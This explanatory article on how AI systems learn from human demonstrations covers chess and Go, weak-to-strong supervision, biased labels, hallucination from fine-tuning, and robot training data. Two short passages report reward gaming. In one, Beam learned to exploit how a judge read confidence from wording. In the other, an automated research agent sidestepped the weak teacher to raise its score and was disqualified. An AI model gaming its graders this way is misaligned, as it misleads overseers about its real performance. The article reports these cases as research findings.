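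Abreu and colleagues prove that a model can outperform the two experts it imitates only if the expert who writes more about a question also tends to answer it better. In their experiments, a model could reach nearly perfect accuracy even when each simulated expert knew only 1% of the facts, provided there were enough experts and they wrote mainly about what they knew.

The researchers also tested questions that no single expert could answer. For example, one expert might know who someone's mother is, and another might know where the mother was born. A model that had learned both kinds of fact was right 34% of the time when asked directly for the mother's birthplace, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. When it first wrote down the intermediate fact, such as the mother's name, it was right more than 60% of the time. The model had been trained on 80,000 similar two-step questions,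 so it had examples of how to combine facts, though not these particular ones.

Developers can also choose which demonstrations a model learns from. Suppose 60% of a programmer's solutions to each problem pass the tests, and the developer discards those that fail. A model that perfectly copies the rest will always pass the tests on those problems. The tests provide information that the demonstrations lack. They can't help with a problem the programmer never solves, because the developer would have no solutions to keep.

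Combining the good parts of different demonstrations also takes extra information. For example, one driver might take 10 minutes over the first half of a route and 20 over the second, while another does the reverse, so both take 30 minutes. A model that imitates a driver picked at random for each half also averages 30 minutes. A model trained with the times for each half can combine the two fast halves and finish in 20. Offline reinforcement learning, which learns from fixed recordings with rewards attached, is designed to make such improvements.

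### From human moves to self-play

A system that begins by imitating people can improve further by learning from another signal, such as whether it wins a game. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how Google DeepMind did this with its Go program, AlphaGo. DeepMind first trained a network on about 30 million positions from strong human players' games, and it learned to predict the player's move 57% of the time. The network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the moves in games it won more probable and those in games it lost less probable. The improved network beat the one that only copied people in more than 80% of games. AlphaGo combined networks like these with a search through possible continuations, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games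 to one.

Its successor, AlphaGo Zero (2017), used no human games. It started with the rules and random play, then repeated these steps:

1. At each turn, search ahead with the current network's suggestions to find a better move than the network would choose alone.
2. Play the game to the end and record who won.
3. Train the network to predict the moves the search favoured and the winner of the game.

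After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. Its network still learned by copying a demonstrator, but the demonstrator was the same network aided by a search through possible moves, so it improved as the network did. For comparison, DeepMind also trained a similar network on human games. That network predicted professionals' moves better but played Go worse.

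Go suits this approach unusually well because the rules determine the winner exactly and a computer can play millions of games quickly. Mathematics has some of the same advantages when a program can check each step of a proof. DeepMind's AlphaProof began with about 100,000 human-written formal proofs, then generated 100 million more by reinforcement learning. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

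### Does human data limit progress?

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton argue that other fields will follow the same course. They predict that data from AI systems' own interactions with the world will eventually far exceed the human data used to train them. They say developers have used, or will soon use, most of the human data good enough to improve a strong system. Human data also can't contain theorems and scientific discoveries that no one has made yet.

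Silver and Sutton also object to relying on human judgement as a reward. An expert who rates a cake recipe without anyone baking it may reject a good recipe because it looks odd. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure what happens, such as whether people enjoyed the cake, how a student did in an exam or how strong a new material is. They give the example of a system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago, which might attribute physical events to spirits. Pooling demonstrations would not correct this error, because most of the demonstrators would share it, but experiments could.

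The chess models surpassed every player they learned from, so Silver and Sutton overstate the limit when they say that systems built around human data "cannot go beyond existing human knowledge". Judging a behaviour can also be easier than producing it, so systems trained on preferences can do things their judges can't, such as the simulated backflip. But Silver and Sutton's argument does apply to a strategy that no demonstrator uses and no judge would recognise as good.

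Human data still matters, partly as a source of starting ability. Even DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which learned to reason without demonstrations, started from a model pretrained on human text. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier game-playing systems did not progress from simulations to open-ended problems, and that human data gave later systems much broader abilities.

Human data can also serve as a source of goals. The rules of Go define winning, but a request to "improve my fitness" doesn't specify a reward. Silver and Sutton suggest a network that would turn the request into some combination of heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and adjust it when the user is dissatisfied. A small amount of human data could then direct a large amount of learning from experience. The essay *Experience Is More Than Reward* objects that Silver and Sutton do not explain how this would work in practice. It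 also points out that people can use language to give a system new observations and corrections as it learns, so language need not be a fixed record of old answers.

Nemotron-Cascade 2, the NVIDIA model from 2026 that reached gold-medal level on the 2025 Olympiad problems, is an example of how training now combines these signals. It is small by current standards, so it doesn't show the most AI can do in mathematics, but NVIDIA has described its training in detail. After pretraining, copying solutions, reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation all contributed to its ability. Models that had learned partly from rewards wrote nearly all of the solutions it copied, so human demonstrations alone don't explain that ability.

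### Can a weak teacher train a stronger student?

If AI systems become better than people at most tasks, people will have to train them with examples and judgements that are often wrong. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a version of this problem at OpenAI by replacing the people with a small model. They trained the small model on correct answers, used it to label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained the larger model on correct answers, to see what it could do with a good teacher. Their measure of success is the performance gap recovered:

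(student's score − teacher's score) / (student's score with correct answers − teacher's score)

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75%, and the same student trained on correct answers 90%, the gap recovered is 0.5. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would also score 60%, so its gap recovered would be 0.

The students nearly always outperformed their teachers. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when taught by a model at the level of GPT-2. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest teachers, but more than 40% when teacher and student were closer in ability. In predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%.

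The likely reason is that the student already knew much of what it needed from pretraining and used the labels mainly to learn which task to do. The teacher's mistakes were harder to learn than the correct pattern, and larger students copied them less. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited labels, the student should learn to copy the teacher perfectly, and they saw signs of this. When the student was much more capable than the teacher, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned more of the teacher's errors.

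The student copied less when it was also rewarded for being confident in its own answers, even when it disagreed with the teacher. With the weakest teacher and strongest student, this raised the typical share of the gap recovered on language questions from about 25% to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, training a series of increasingly large models, each teaching the next, helped. Neither method worked on every task.

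The comparison with human teachers has weaknesses too. GPT-4 was trained on a great deal of text by people who could do these tasks well, but no such text will exist for abilities that no person has. A future model may also be so good at predicting people that it can easily copy their mistakes.

*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the error of a student trained on a weaker teacher's labels. It concludes that the teacher must generalise well and that the student should not train on those labels for too long. *Trust Functions* (2026) trains a separate predictor to estimate from the teacher's internal activity which of its labels are likely to be right. The student learns only from those labels, and can then teach a stronger student in the same way.

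Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports a much larger gain on a small pair of models. Two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods to predict which chat answers people prefer, and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working in parallel for five more days, recovered 97%. Their best method also recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes one method that estimates how reliable the teacher is on each kind of example. It then combines the teacher's label with the strong model's own guess, relying more on the guess where the teacher is unreliable. This recovered 78% of the gap on the chat data. But when Wen and colleagues tried it on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was only half a point, too small to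 distinguish from chance.

The 97% result also depended on letting the agents submit as many attempts as they liked and see how each one scored against the correct answers. The experiment is meant to represent people supervising a system that knows more than they do, and those people would not have the correct answers. Some of the agents' methods did not use the weak teacher at all. On the mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the strong model to choose it. The researchers disqualified that entry because the experiment was meant to test learning from the weak teacher.

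## What happens when the demonstrators are mistaken or biased?

Combining many people's judgements can cancel the mistakes that differ from one person to the next, but it keeps the mistakes they have in common. Suppose several people mark an application out of 100. Each mark is what the applicant deserves, plus a bias b that all the markers share, plus a random error of typical size s that differs from marker to marker. If a model learns the average mark of n people, its own typical error is

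√(b² + s²/n)

With b = −3 and s = 10, this comes to 10.4 points for one marker, 3.2 for a hundred and 3.0 for ten thousand. Adding more markers never brings it below 3.

Removing the random error also concentrates the bias on people near the cut-off. Suppose the markers take three points off women's applications and interview anyone with a mark of 60 or more. Among applicants who deserve 62, a single marker would interview 46% of the women and 58% of the men, while a model that has learned the average mark would interview none of the women and all of the men. Among applicants who deserve 70, a single marker would interview 76% of the women and 84% of the men, while the model would interview everyone.

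### An admissions program that matched its staff

St George's Hospital Medical School in London had about 2,000 applicants a year and interviewed about a quarter of them. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988) describes how a member of staff, Dr Franglen, wrote a computer program to do the first round of selection. Franglen wanted to save work and to remove inconsistencies between the people making the selections. Franglen studied how the staff chose and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores correlated 90–95% with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection.

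The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. Women and people from ethnic minorities got lower scores, whatever their academic record. As many as 60 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race. Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program only reflected the bias already in the staff's decisions. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm from automated systems, includes the case, although Franglen fitted the program to the staff's choices by hand.

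The high correlation did not reveal the bias, because it measured agreement with the panel. A program that treated women fairly would have agreed with the panel less and looked worse. Many staff did not know what the program contained, and those who did failed to report the bias. In December 1986 two senior lecturers, Dr Burke and Dr Collier, reported it to the Commission for Racial Equality, a public body that enforced the law against racial discrimination.

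The commission published its findings in February 1988. According to a minister's reply to Parliament in Hansard's *St George's Medical School* (1988), the school accepted them and revised its admissions procedures. It also offered places to three applicants it had previously rejected. The commission recommended that all staff involved in selection find out what such a program contains, and that the national application form ask about race so that schools could compare the applicants they accepted with those who applied.

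Changing the procedures at St George's did nothing about the attitudes the program had copied, which probably existed elsewhere too. About 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster, another London medical school. Without knowing who had applied to each school, nobody could tell how much of that difference came from discrimination.

### Predicting what happens instead of what a judge decides

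A judge decides whether to release or jail a defendant awaiting trial based on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. A developer could train a model to copy judges' decisions, as St George's copied its staff, or to predict what defendants do after release. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) took the second approach in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. In one simulation, using these predictions to decide whom to release cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the same gains were possible while reducing racial disparities.

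Copying the judges would mainly have removed their inconsistency. Mullainathan, an economist who worked on the bail study, notes that different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and that the same judge's decisions vary from day to day. But judges also systematically release many high-risk people while jailing low-risk ones, and a model trained to copy them would learn to do the same.

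Predicting outcomes has its own difficulty, called the selective labels problem. The records show what released defendants did, but not what jailed defendants would have done. Suppose judges jail young defendants who seem agitated in court and release the calm ones, but the records don't mention courtroom behavior. If 10% of the calm ones commit a crime, the model will estimate a 10% risk for all young defendants, including agitated ones whose true risk might be 40%. Judges would then seem to be jailing low-risk people for no reason.

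Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this partly by comparing judges, who see similar defendants because courts assign cases almost at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, who go on to commit 18 crimes, and a stricter judge releases 80 of 100, who commit 15. The model picks the 10 people it rates riskiest among the lenient judge's 90. If those 10 committed 6 of the 18 crimes, jailing them would have left 80 people free who committed 12 crimes, 3 fewer than the 80 released by the stricter judge. This comparison uses only people whose behaviour after release is on record.

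The record of outcomes cannot show what would happen if courts released people whom even the most lenient judges jail. It also does not settle what the model should predict. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that judges may care especially about violent crime or racial inequity, which a prediction of crime in general leaves out. The record may also be biased. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) give the example of COMPAS, a much-debated program that predicts reoffending. Its developers trained it on rearrests, which also depend on whom the police choose to arrest.

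### When the labels answer a different question

Balagopalan and colleagues also showed that labels can be misleading even when the people who supply them are not especially biased or careless. They invented a dress code, a school meals policy, a rule about dogs in apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. Online workers then labelled 2,000 images or comments for each rule, in one of two ways:

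- In the descriptive version, people did not see the rule. They said whether each of the three features was present, and the researchers counted a violation if the answer to any of them was yes.
- In the normative version, people saw the rule and said whether the image or comment broke it. They then picked the features that justified their answer.

Twenty people labelled each item in each version. The descriptive labels were harsher, even though the rules depended only on the three features, so the two versions should have produced the same results. The share of people whose answers implied a violation was 15 to 20 percentage points higher for meals and dogs, and less than 8 points higher for clothing and comments.

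Some of this difference could come from counting a violation whenever any one feature was present. If people wrongly see each of three features 10% of the time, independently, 27% of harmless items will count as violations. But when each feature was compared separately, people judging violations were also less likely to say it was present for 11 of the 12 features. Telling the descriptive group what the labels were for, such as deciding whether clothes suited an office or school, did not remove the difference.

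Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they judge whether someone broke a rule. Wrongly saying that someone broke a dress code could get them into trouble in a way that wrongly calling their skirt short would not.

Models trained on the two sets of labels differed in the same way. The researchers tested them on new items, comparing their outputs with people's judgements of whether the rule was broken. The models trained on descriptive labels were less accurate and flagged more violations that people did not see. The loss of accuracy was about as large as from randomly corrupting 20–40% of the labels or discarding at least half of the training data. For online comments, switching to normative labels improved accuracy by 5.5%, compared with 2.1% for switching to a larger model. Having twenty labels per item did not help, because all twenty people had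 answered the same unsuitable question.

The remedy is to ask people for the judgement the model will have to make, which costs more than reusing existing descriptions. This won't correct a prejudice that affects those judgements, as at St George's, where the program matched exactly the judgements it was meant to replace. Balagopalan and colleagues recommend collecting labels under conditions designed to limit bias. They also note that people in other places or cultures might judge the same rules differently from their participants, who all came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk.

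### Falsehoods that people often repeat

For language models, the shared errors include popular myths. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of how often models repeat such myths, calls these answers imitative falsehoods and describes them as unlikely to go away with larger models. If 70% of the texts that discuss whether cracking your knuckles causes arthritis wrongly say that it does, the log loss trains the model to say so 70% of the time, and a larger model can match this figure more closely. Lowering the temperature removed individual players' blunders in chess, but here lowering it to 0.5 would make the model repeat the myth 84% of the time.

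The large models of 2021 were much less truthful than people on the *TruthfulQA* test. Since then, developers have also trained models with preferences and rewards, which favours true answers over common ones, at least when the people or programs judging the answers know which are true. A judge who believes a myth will reward answers that repeat it. *TruthfulQA* warned that a good score would not show that a model was truthful in a specialised field.

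The 2026 *Beam Model Technical Report* includes factual tests that are hard because they cover details few people know. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, Reflection's Beam scored 41.8%, while Kimi-K3 had the highest score of the models compared, at 53.7%. Most of the wrong answers are probably not popular myths, since hardly anyone writes about these subjects. A model that lacks a fact can still answer "I don't know", but demonstrations may have taught it to guess.

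### Correct answers that teach a model to guess

An accurate demonstration can still teach a model to make things up, as Leo Gao argued in a 2021 post, *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. This can happen when the demonstrator knows something the model does not. Suppose a demonstrator correctly answers that a place called Benedict is in Hubbard County, a fact the model has never come across. Training makes "Hubbard County" more probable after that question, but the only useful lesson the model can apply to other questions is to name a place without hesitation, whether or not it knows the right one. Conversely, if a demonstrator replies "I don't know" to a question the model could have answered, the model learns to hold back answers it knows.

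Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the argument on a version of Google's PaLM 2. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. The researchers asked the model each question 170 times, varying the examples in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on equally sized sets of questions and answers with different shares of unknown facts.

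The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. After 5 to 10 passes through the data, when its accuracy on new questions was highest, it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones, and the unknown ones had done almost no harm. By 50 passes it had learned everything in the training set, and its accuracy had fallen. A simple formula described the results well:

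accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the fraction of the whole training set made up of known facts the model has learned to answer, and U is the fraction made up of unknown facts it has learned to answer. If half the examples are unknown, a model scores about 41% when it has learned only the known half and about 36% when it has learned both halves.

Training on unknown facts also made the model worse at recalling facts it had previously got right every time. After a short period of training on unknown facts alone, it still got 95.6% of the previously known facts right, but after 50 passes through the training data it got only 55.8% right. The model also got worse at kinds of question that weren't in the training set, so learning where unfamiliar places were could make it worse at saying who founded a company.

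Stopping training early or removing the unknown facts avoided most of the harm. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". The table, calculated from their results, shows the outcomes per 100 test questions when half the training examples were unknown.

| Training | Label for unknown facts | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
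| Stopped early | True answer | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| Stopped early | "I don't know" | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| 50 passes | True answer | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| 50 passes | "I don't know" | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

The new labels removed more than half of the wrong answers, but also some correct ones. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The method is harder to apply to long answers, where one paragraph may contain a dozen facts and someone would have to find out which of them the model has learned.

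Removing every example that the model can't already answer reliably would also be a mistake. Fine-tuning on facts that it got right only some of the time gave 43.6% accuracy, compared with 40.5% from fine-tuning on facts that it always got right. Training on facts that it sometimes gets wrong apparently helps the model use what it has only partly learned.

### Do new facts encourage guessing or damage old ones?

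Later work supports two explanations of these results. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises a 2024 finding that, when a fine-tuned model is asked a question it can't answer, it imitates the responses that went with unknown facts in its training data. This is what Gao's argument predicts. The paper also cites evidence that newly learned answers become more probable in unrelated contexts, which suggests that the new facts interfere with old ones.

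In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) set out to separate these explanations. They first reproduced the effect in a small Qwen model. Its accuracy on familiar facts left out of the training set rose to 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned 8,000 new facts. Accuracy did not fall this way when they trained the model only on facts it already knew.

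They then taught the model up to a million invented facts about which country a place is in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", made from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. With a million new facts, the realistic names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points, and the codes by no more than 4. This suggests that learning to answer unfamiliar questions wasn't the whole problem, because then the codes should have done as much harm as the names. With 10,000 facts, mixtures of the two had effects in between, and the more a name's internal representation resembled those of real cities, the more the model forgot.

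Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model's memory as a store in which similar names overlap. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the model's score for Greece as Milan's country, in proportion to the overlap between the two names. The effects of many new facts partly cancel, so in this account a hundred times as many facts cause only about ten times as much disturbance. The model forgets where Milan is once another country's score exceeds Italy's.

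To reduce this forgetting, the researchers train the model briefly on known facts, save a copy, and then train on the new facts while penalising the model when its probabilities differ from the saved copy's. This is a form of self-distillation, but the teacher is the saved copy, which doesn't read an expert's solution. The method cut the loss of familiar facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly all the new facts. On Alpaca, a public set of instructions with example responses, the loss fell from 7.4 points to 1.7.

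These experiments are good evidence that interference makes models forget, but weaker evidence about guessing. Kaplan and colleagues count an error as a hallucination only if the model answered the question correctly before fine-tuning, while Gao's argument is mainly about questions the model never knew the answer to. The results with "I don't know" labels fit both explanations, because the labels remove both the new fact and the example of answering confidently. A model trained with self-distillation may keep its knowledge of Milan and still invent a location for Benedict.

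### Training Beam to say when it does not know

An example of admitting ignorance is useful only if the model doesn't know the answer, and models differ in what they know. A person can't write such examples without first finding out what the model knows, so Reflection took them from an earlier version of Beam that had already had some of this training. Reflection generated short questions from web documents, such as who invented "Two-Alarm Chili", and had the earlier model attempt each one 16 times at each of six levels of reasoning effort.

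If most attempts at a question were admissions of ignorance and any others were wrong, Reflection used an admission as the demonstration. If most were correct and any others were admissions, it used a correct answer. About two-thirds of the demonstrations were admissions of ignorance. Beam had rarely declined to answer before this, so reinforcement learning would have had few admissions to strengthen.

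The reinforcement learning stage gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. A model with probability p of being right earns p on average by answering, so it should answer only when p is above 0.5. If declining earned nothing, even a guess with a 20% chance of being right would be worth making. Reflection had first tried five levels of reward based on how confident an answer sounded, but the model learned to exploit the way the judge inferred confidence from wording.

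During training, Beam made fewer confident errors on new questions, while its accuracy on questions it already knew stayed about the same. It also became less likely to reason its way to a wrong answer when it could have declined. Of the questions it declined at low reasoning effort, Beam answered 41% wrongly at high effort before reinforcement learning and 12% afterwards.

Reflection acknowledges that Beam learned no new facts from this, so it improved by giving fewer wrong answers, not more right ones. Other models still do better overall. On AA-Omniscience, an index that accounts for correct answers, wrong answers and refusals to guess, Beam scored 10.8 and GLM-5.3 scored 22.6. The threshold of 0.5 is a choice, and someone asking about a drug dose would probably want the model to be far more than 50% sure.

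Reflection also had to discard questions that the model got wrong in all 16 attempts, because equal rewards provide no training signal. The training would therefore not correct a myth that the model repeats every time.

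## How are robots, cars and computer-using agents taught by demonstration?

Language models learn mostly from text that people had already written. Physical work has left far fewer usable records, because an ordinary video of someone folding a shirt doesn't show exactly where each finger was or how hard it pulled. The results are also harder to check, since a program can mark a mathematics answer, but in many robot projects a person still has to judge whether the shirt is properly folded. Developers of robots and self-driving cars therefore still rely heavily on recordings of people doing the task.

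### Recording physical work

The most direct method is remote control, or teleoperation. A person steers the robot's arms while a computer records the camera images, joint positions and commands. The robot can physically perform every recorded action because it did so during the demonstration. But the method is slow. Bıyık writes in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback* that each new task usually requires hundreds of good demonstrations, which people without technical training cannot easily provide. The recordings may also leave out touch. The robot in *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) stores joint positions, gripper positions and three camera views, so these recordings include no direct measure of the force its arm applies when it presses ground coffee flat.

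People can record demonstrations without a robot by doing the task with a hand-held gripper like the robot's. Software then works out the gripper's path from camera images. Researchers used such grippers to collect more than 40,000 demonstrations for *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024). The software can lose track of the gripper in front of plain surfaces, and about one recording in ten was unusable. Because the person works without the robot's arm, they may also reach behind a tap at an angle that the robot's joints don't allow.

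A camera worn on the head captures ordinary work done with bare hands, but it leaves out more information than the other methods do. The video doesn't show how firmly the person is gripping an object. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) gives an example from Objectways, a company in the southern Indian city of Karur that sells such recordings. Many people in India eat from steel plates, which survive a hard grip and a fall. A robot that gripped an American ceramic plate as firmly could smash it.

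Software also has to estimate the path of the person's hand and convert it into movements for a robot hand of a different shape. This is difficult when the camera moves or an object hides the fingers. According to *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026), published in Fortune, developers also request wrist-level footage that shows exactly when a hand touches something.

None of these methods records what the person was thinking. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues note that demonstrators draw on preferences as well as memory, and the recording contains neither. For example, two people may put the same cup in different places, and a video would not show why.

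### Training a vision-language-action model

A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. The robotics company Physical Intelligence described a recent one in *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026). It has about 5 billion parameters. Some 4 billion come from Gemma 3, a Google model that had already learned from images and text, and another 860 million form an "action expert" that produces the movements. Training works roughly as follows:

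1. Collect remote-control demonstrations from many types of robot, along with earlier models' own attempts, human corrections, first-person videos, and images and text from the web.
2. Label robot recordings with the task, the current step, the total time taken, a quality score from 1 to 5, and any stretches in which the robot made a mistake.
3. Give the model the images, joint positions and labels, and train it to predict the next 50 actions, which is one second of movement on most of the robots.
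4. Leave out some of the labels at random, so that the model also learns to work without them.

The large part of the model learns to predict movements as tokens, while the action expert produces them by removing noise. When the robot works, its prompt specifies a quality of 5, no mistakes and a time near the fast end of the recorded times. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of the 50 predicted actions before the model predicts again.

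The labels help with demonstrations of uneven quality, which are a problem for plain behaviour cloning. If half the recordings show careful folding and half show sloppy folding, a clone will be sloppy about half the time. A model trained with quality labels can learn from both and still fold carefully when prompted to. Ai and colleagues tested this on laundry by training eight models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of the human demonstrations, with and without the labels. As they added worse data, performance kept improving for the models with labels but could decline for those without.

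For some prompts, a separate image generator also draws a picture of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. In the training data, food always went from the fridge to the microwave. When the researchers asked the robot to move food from the microwave to the fridge, the picture was critical to success because it showed a result different from the one the robot had learned to produce.

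A person can also teach π0.7 a longer task by talking it through the steps, such as opening an air fryer and picking up a sweet potato. The researchers used these spoken instructions to train a second policy that instructs π0.7 in the person's place. On five tasks, the robot did roughly as well alone as it had with a person coaching it, although nobody had recorded new movements for those tasks.

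### More demonstrations or more varied ones?

Varying the objects and places in demonstrations seems to matter more than adding demonstrations. In the experiments with hand-held grippers, researchers trained robots to pour water from a bottle into a mug and to place a computer mouse on its mat. They varied the number of objects, places and demonstrations separately, then tested each policy on objects or in places that were not in its training data. People scored each stage of the task, and the researchers converted the total to a scale from 0 to 1.

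With 8 training objects, scores on new objects passed 0.8, and with 32 they passed 0.9. New places were harder than new objects. Performance improved roughly as a power law with the number of training objects or places, but extra demonstrations with the same object or in the same place soon stopped helping. The researchers recommend collecting about 50 demonstrations in each of as many places as possible, with a different object in each. Four people collected demonstrations this way for one afternoon, and the resulting policies folded towels and unplugged chargers with about 90% success in eight new places. But each policy did only one task, so these results do not show how many demonstrations a general household robot would need.

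Ai and colleagues found a similar effect across tasks. They trained one model without the 20% of their robot data that had the greatest variety of tasks, and another without a random 20%. The first model did much worse than the second on short tasks for which nobody had collected demonstrations.

First-person video is a cheap source of variety, and three studies from 2026 suggest that more of it helps robots. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) tested policies on RoboTwin, a set of simulated tasks for two-armed robots. The success rate was 69.5% without human video, 71.2% with 100 hours and 80.0% with 10,000 hours. The results roughly fit

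success rate = a + b × log₁₀(hours)

From these figures, b is about 4.4, so each tenfold increase in video, whether from 100 to 1,000 hours or from 1,000 to 10,000, adds about 4.4 percentage points. In unfamiliar scenes, the same kind of formula held for up to 50,000 hours.

*EgoScale* (2026) found an almost perfect relationship of this form between hours of video, from 1,000 to 20,000, and how well a model predicted people's movements in new videos. The hand-held gripper study found that prediction error often did not match performance on a real robot, so this measure should be treated with some caution. In *EgoScale*, however, performance on real robots also improved with more video.

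*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) increased human video from zero to 7,831 hours while keeping the robot data and the number of training steps fixed. Success on four real tasks rose with each of the four increases. With only 20 attempts per task, chance could explain a single rise of a few points, but it is less likely to explain four in a row.

### Using a different body

Demonstrations on one robot can also help another. Physical Intelligence had recorded most of its laundry folding on small, light arms and none on a pair of long, heavy UR5e industrial arms. Its model π0.7 still folded shirts with the heavy arms in 80% of attempts. The model did more than replay the movements of the people who had operated the light arms, because it gripped the cloth from straight above, while they had often tilted the gripper.

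Ten experienced operators, with an average of 375 hours of practice on other tasks and robots, also tried folding shirts with the heavy arms for the first time. They succeeded 80.6% of the time and completed slightly more of the task on average, 90.9% compared with 85.6%. They would probably have improved with practice.

Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data, but 60–80% of the time on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. They also acknowledge that it is hard to establish whether a task is new. For example, nobody had deliberately recorded the air fryer task, but similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in outside datasets.

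### Adding corrections and rewards

A robot that copies remote-control demonstrations tends to copy their slow pace too. To get past this, Amin and colleagues developed RECAP, a method that combines demonstrations, human corrections and reinforcement learning. They first trained a general model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. For each particular task, they then proceeded as follows:

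1. Fine-tune the general model on demonstrations of the task.
2. Let the robot attempt the task many times, and have people mark each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an expert watches and takes over when the robot goes wrong.
3. Train a second network, the value function, to look at the camera images and predict how many more steps the robot needs to finish. Failed attempts count as a very large number of steps.
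4. Use these predictions to label the robot's actions as positive or negative. Always label the expert's corrections as positive.
5. Fine-tune the general model again on all the data, with the labels as part of its input.
6. Run the robot with the label set to positive, and repeat from step 2 if necessary.

The labels depend on the advantage, which measures how much more progress the robot made than the value function predicted. Suppose the value function predicts that 1,000 steps remain. If the robot takes 50 steps and the prediction falls by 100, to 900, the advantage is 100 − 50 = +50. If the robot instead drops the shirt during those 50 steps and the prediction rises by 20, to 1,020, the advantage is −20 − 50 = −70. An action gets a positive label if its advantage is above a threshold chosen for the task.

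Step 5 is still supervised learning. The model learns to reproduce both good and bad actions, and it learns which label goes with each, much as π0.7 learns from quality scores. Robots trained on the same data with two other reinforcement learning methods folded far fewer shirts per hour.

The corrections resemble DAgger, except that the expert takes control instead of only giving advice. Corrections can show the robot how to recover from a serious mistake, but taking over disrupts the task, and experts do it inconsistently. Corrections also can't easily fix a problem spread across the whole task, such as working too slowly. The robot can learn to work faster from its own attempts, because the value function rewards every step saved.

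On two of the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, the method more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate compared with the same model fine-tuned on demonstrations. The success rate reached about 90% or more on every task except folding varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

The robot took longer to improve at assembling cardboard boxes. Each round used 600 unaided attempts and 360 with an expert ready to take over. Successes per hour fell after the first round, then rose to about twice the starting level after the second. In another test, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with its collar facing up, which the earlier policy often got wrong. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time.

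The T-shirt tests used no human corrections, so they show that practice with rewards can work without them. The box test, which was harder, combined corrections with unaided attempts, so its results don't show how much the corrections helped. People also had to judge each attempt and reset the scene afterwards, which limits how much a robot can practice.

π0.7, a later and more general model, was trained on recordings of π\*0.6 practising. It matched the separate models that RECAP had produced for each task, and was faster on boxes and varied laundry. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) describes an adaptation of RECAP for a humanoid shop robot built on a different model. The adaptation also labels all human corrections as positive.

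That labelling rule assumes that experts always correct well, and it doesn't use all the information in a correction. Bıyık argues that a robot should learn from when people step in and when they don't, since a person who watches and does nothing is probably satisfied.

Bıyık also describes ReWiND, a way to reduce the need for human judges by training a network to score progress from video. The training requires examples of failure, so ReWiND plays part of a successful video backwards. A robot picking up a cup then looks like a robot putting it down or dropping it, and the network learns to lower the score.

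Outside the laboratory, developers often use a simpler cycle. Physical Intelligence says in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) that its partners train a model on recorded demonstrations, test it, and choose what to record next based on where the robot failed. After four days of this, one partner's two-armed robot could smooth the edges of spacers used in its own assembly.

### Cars after ALVINN

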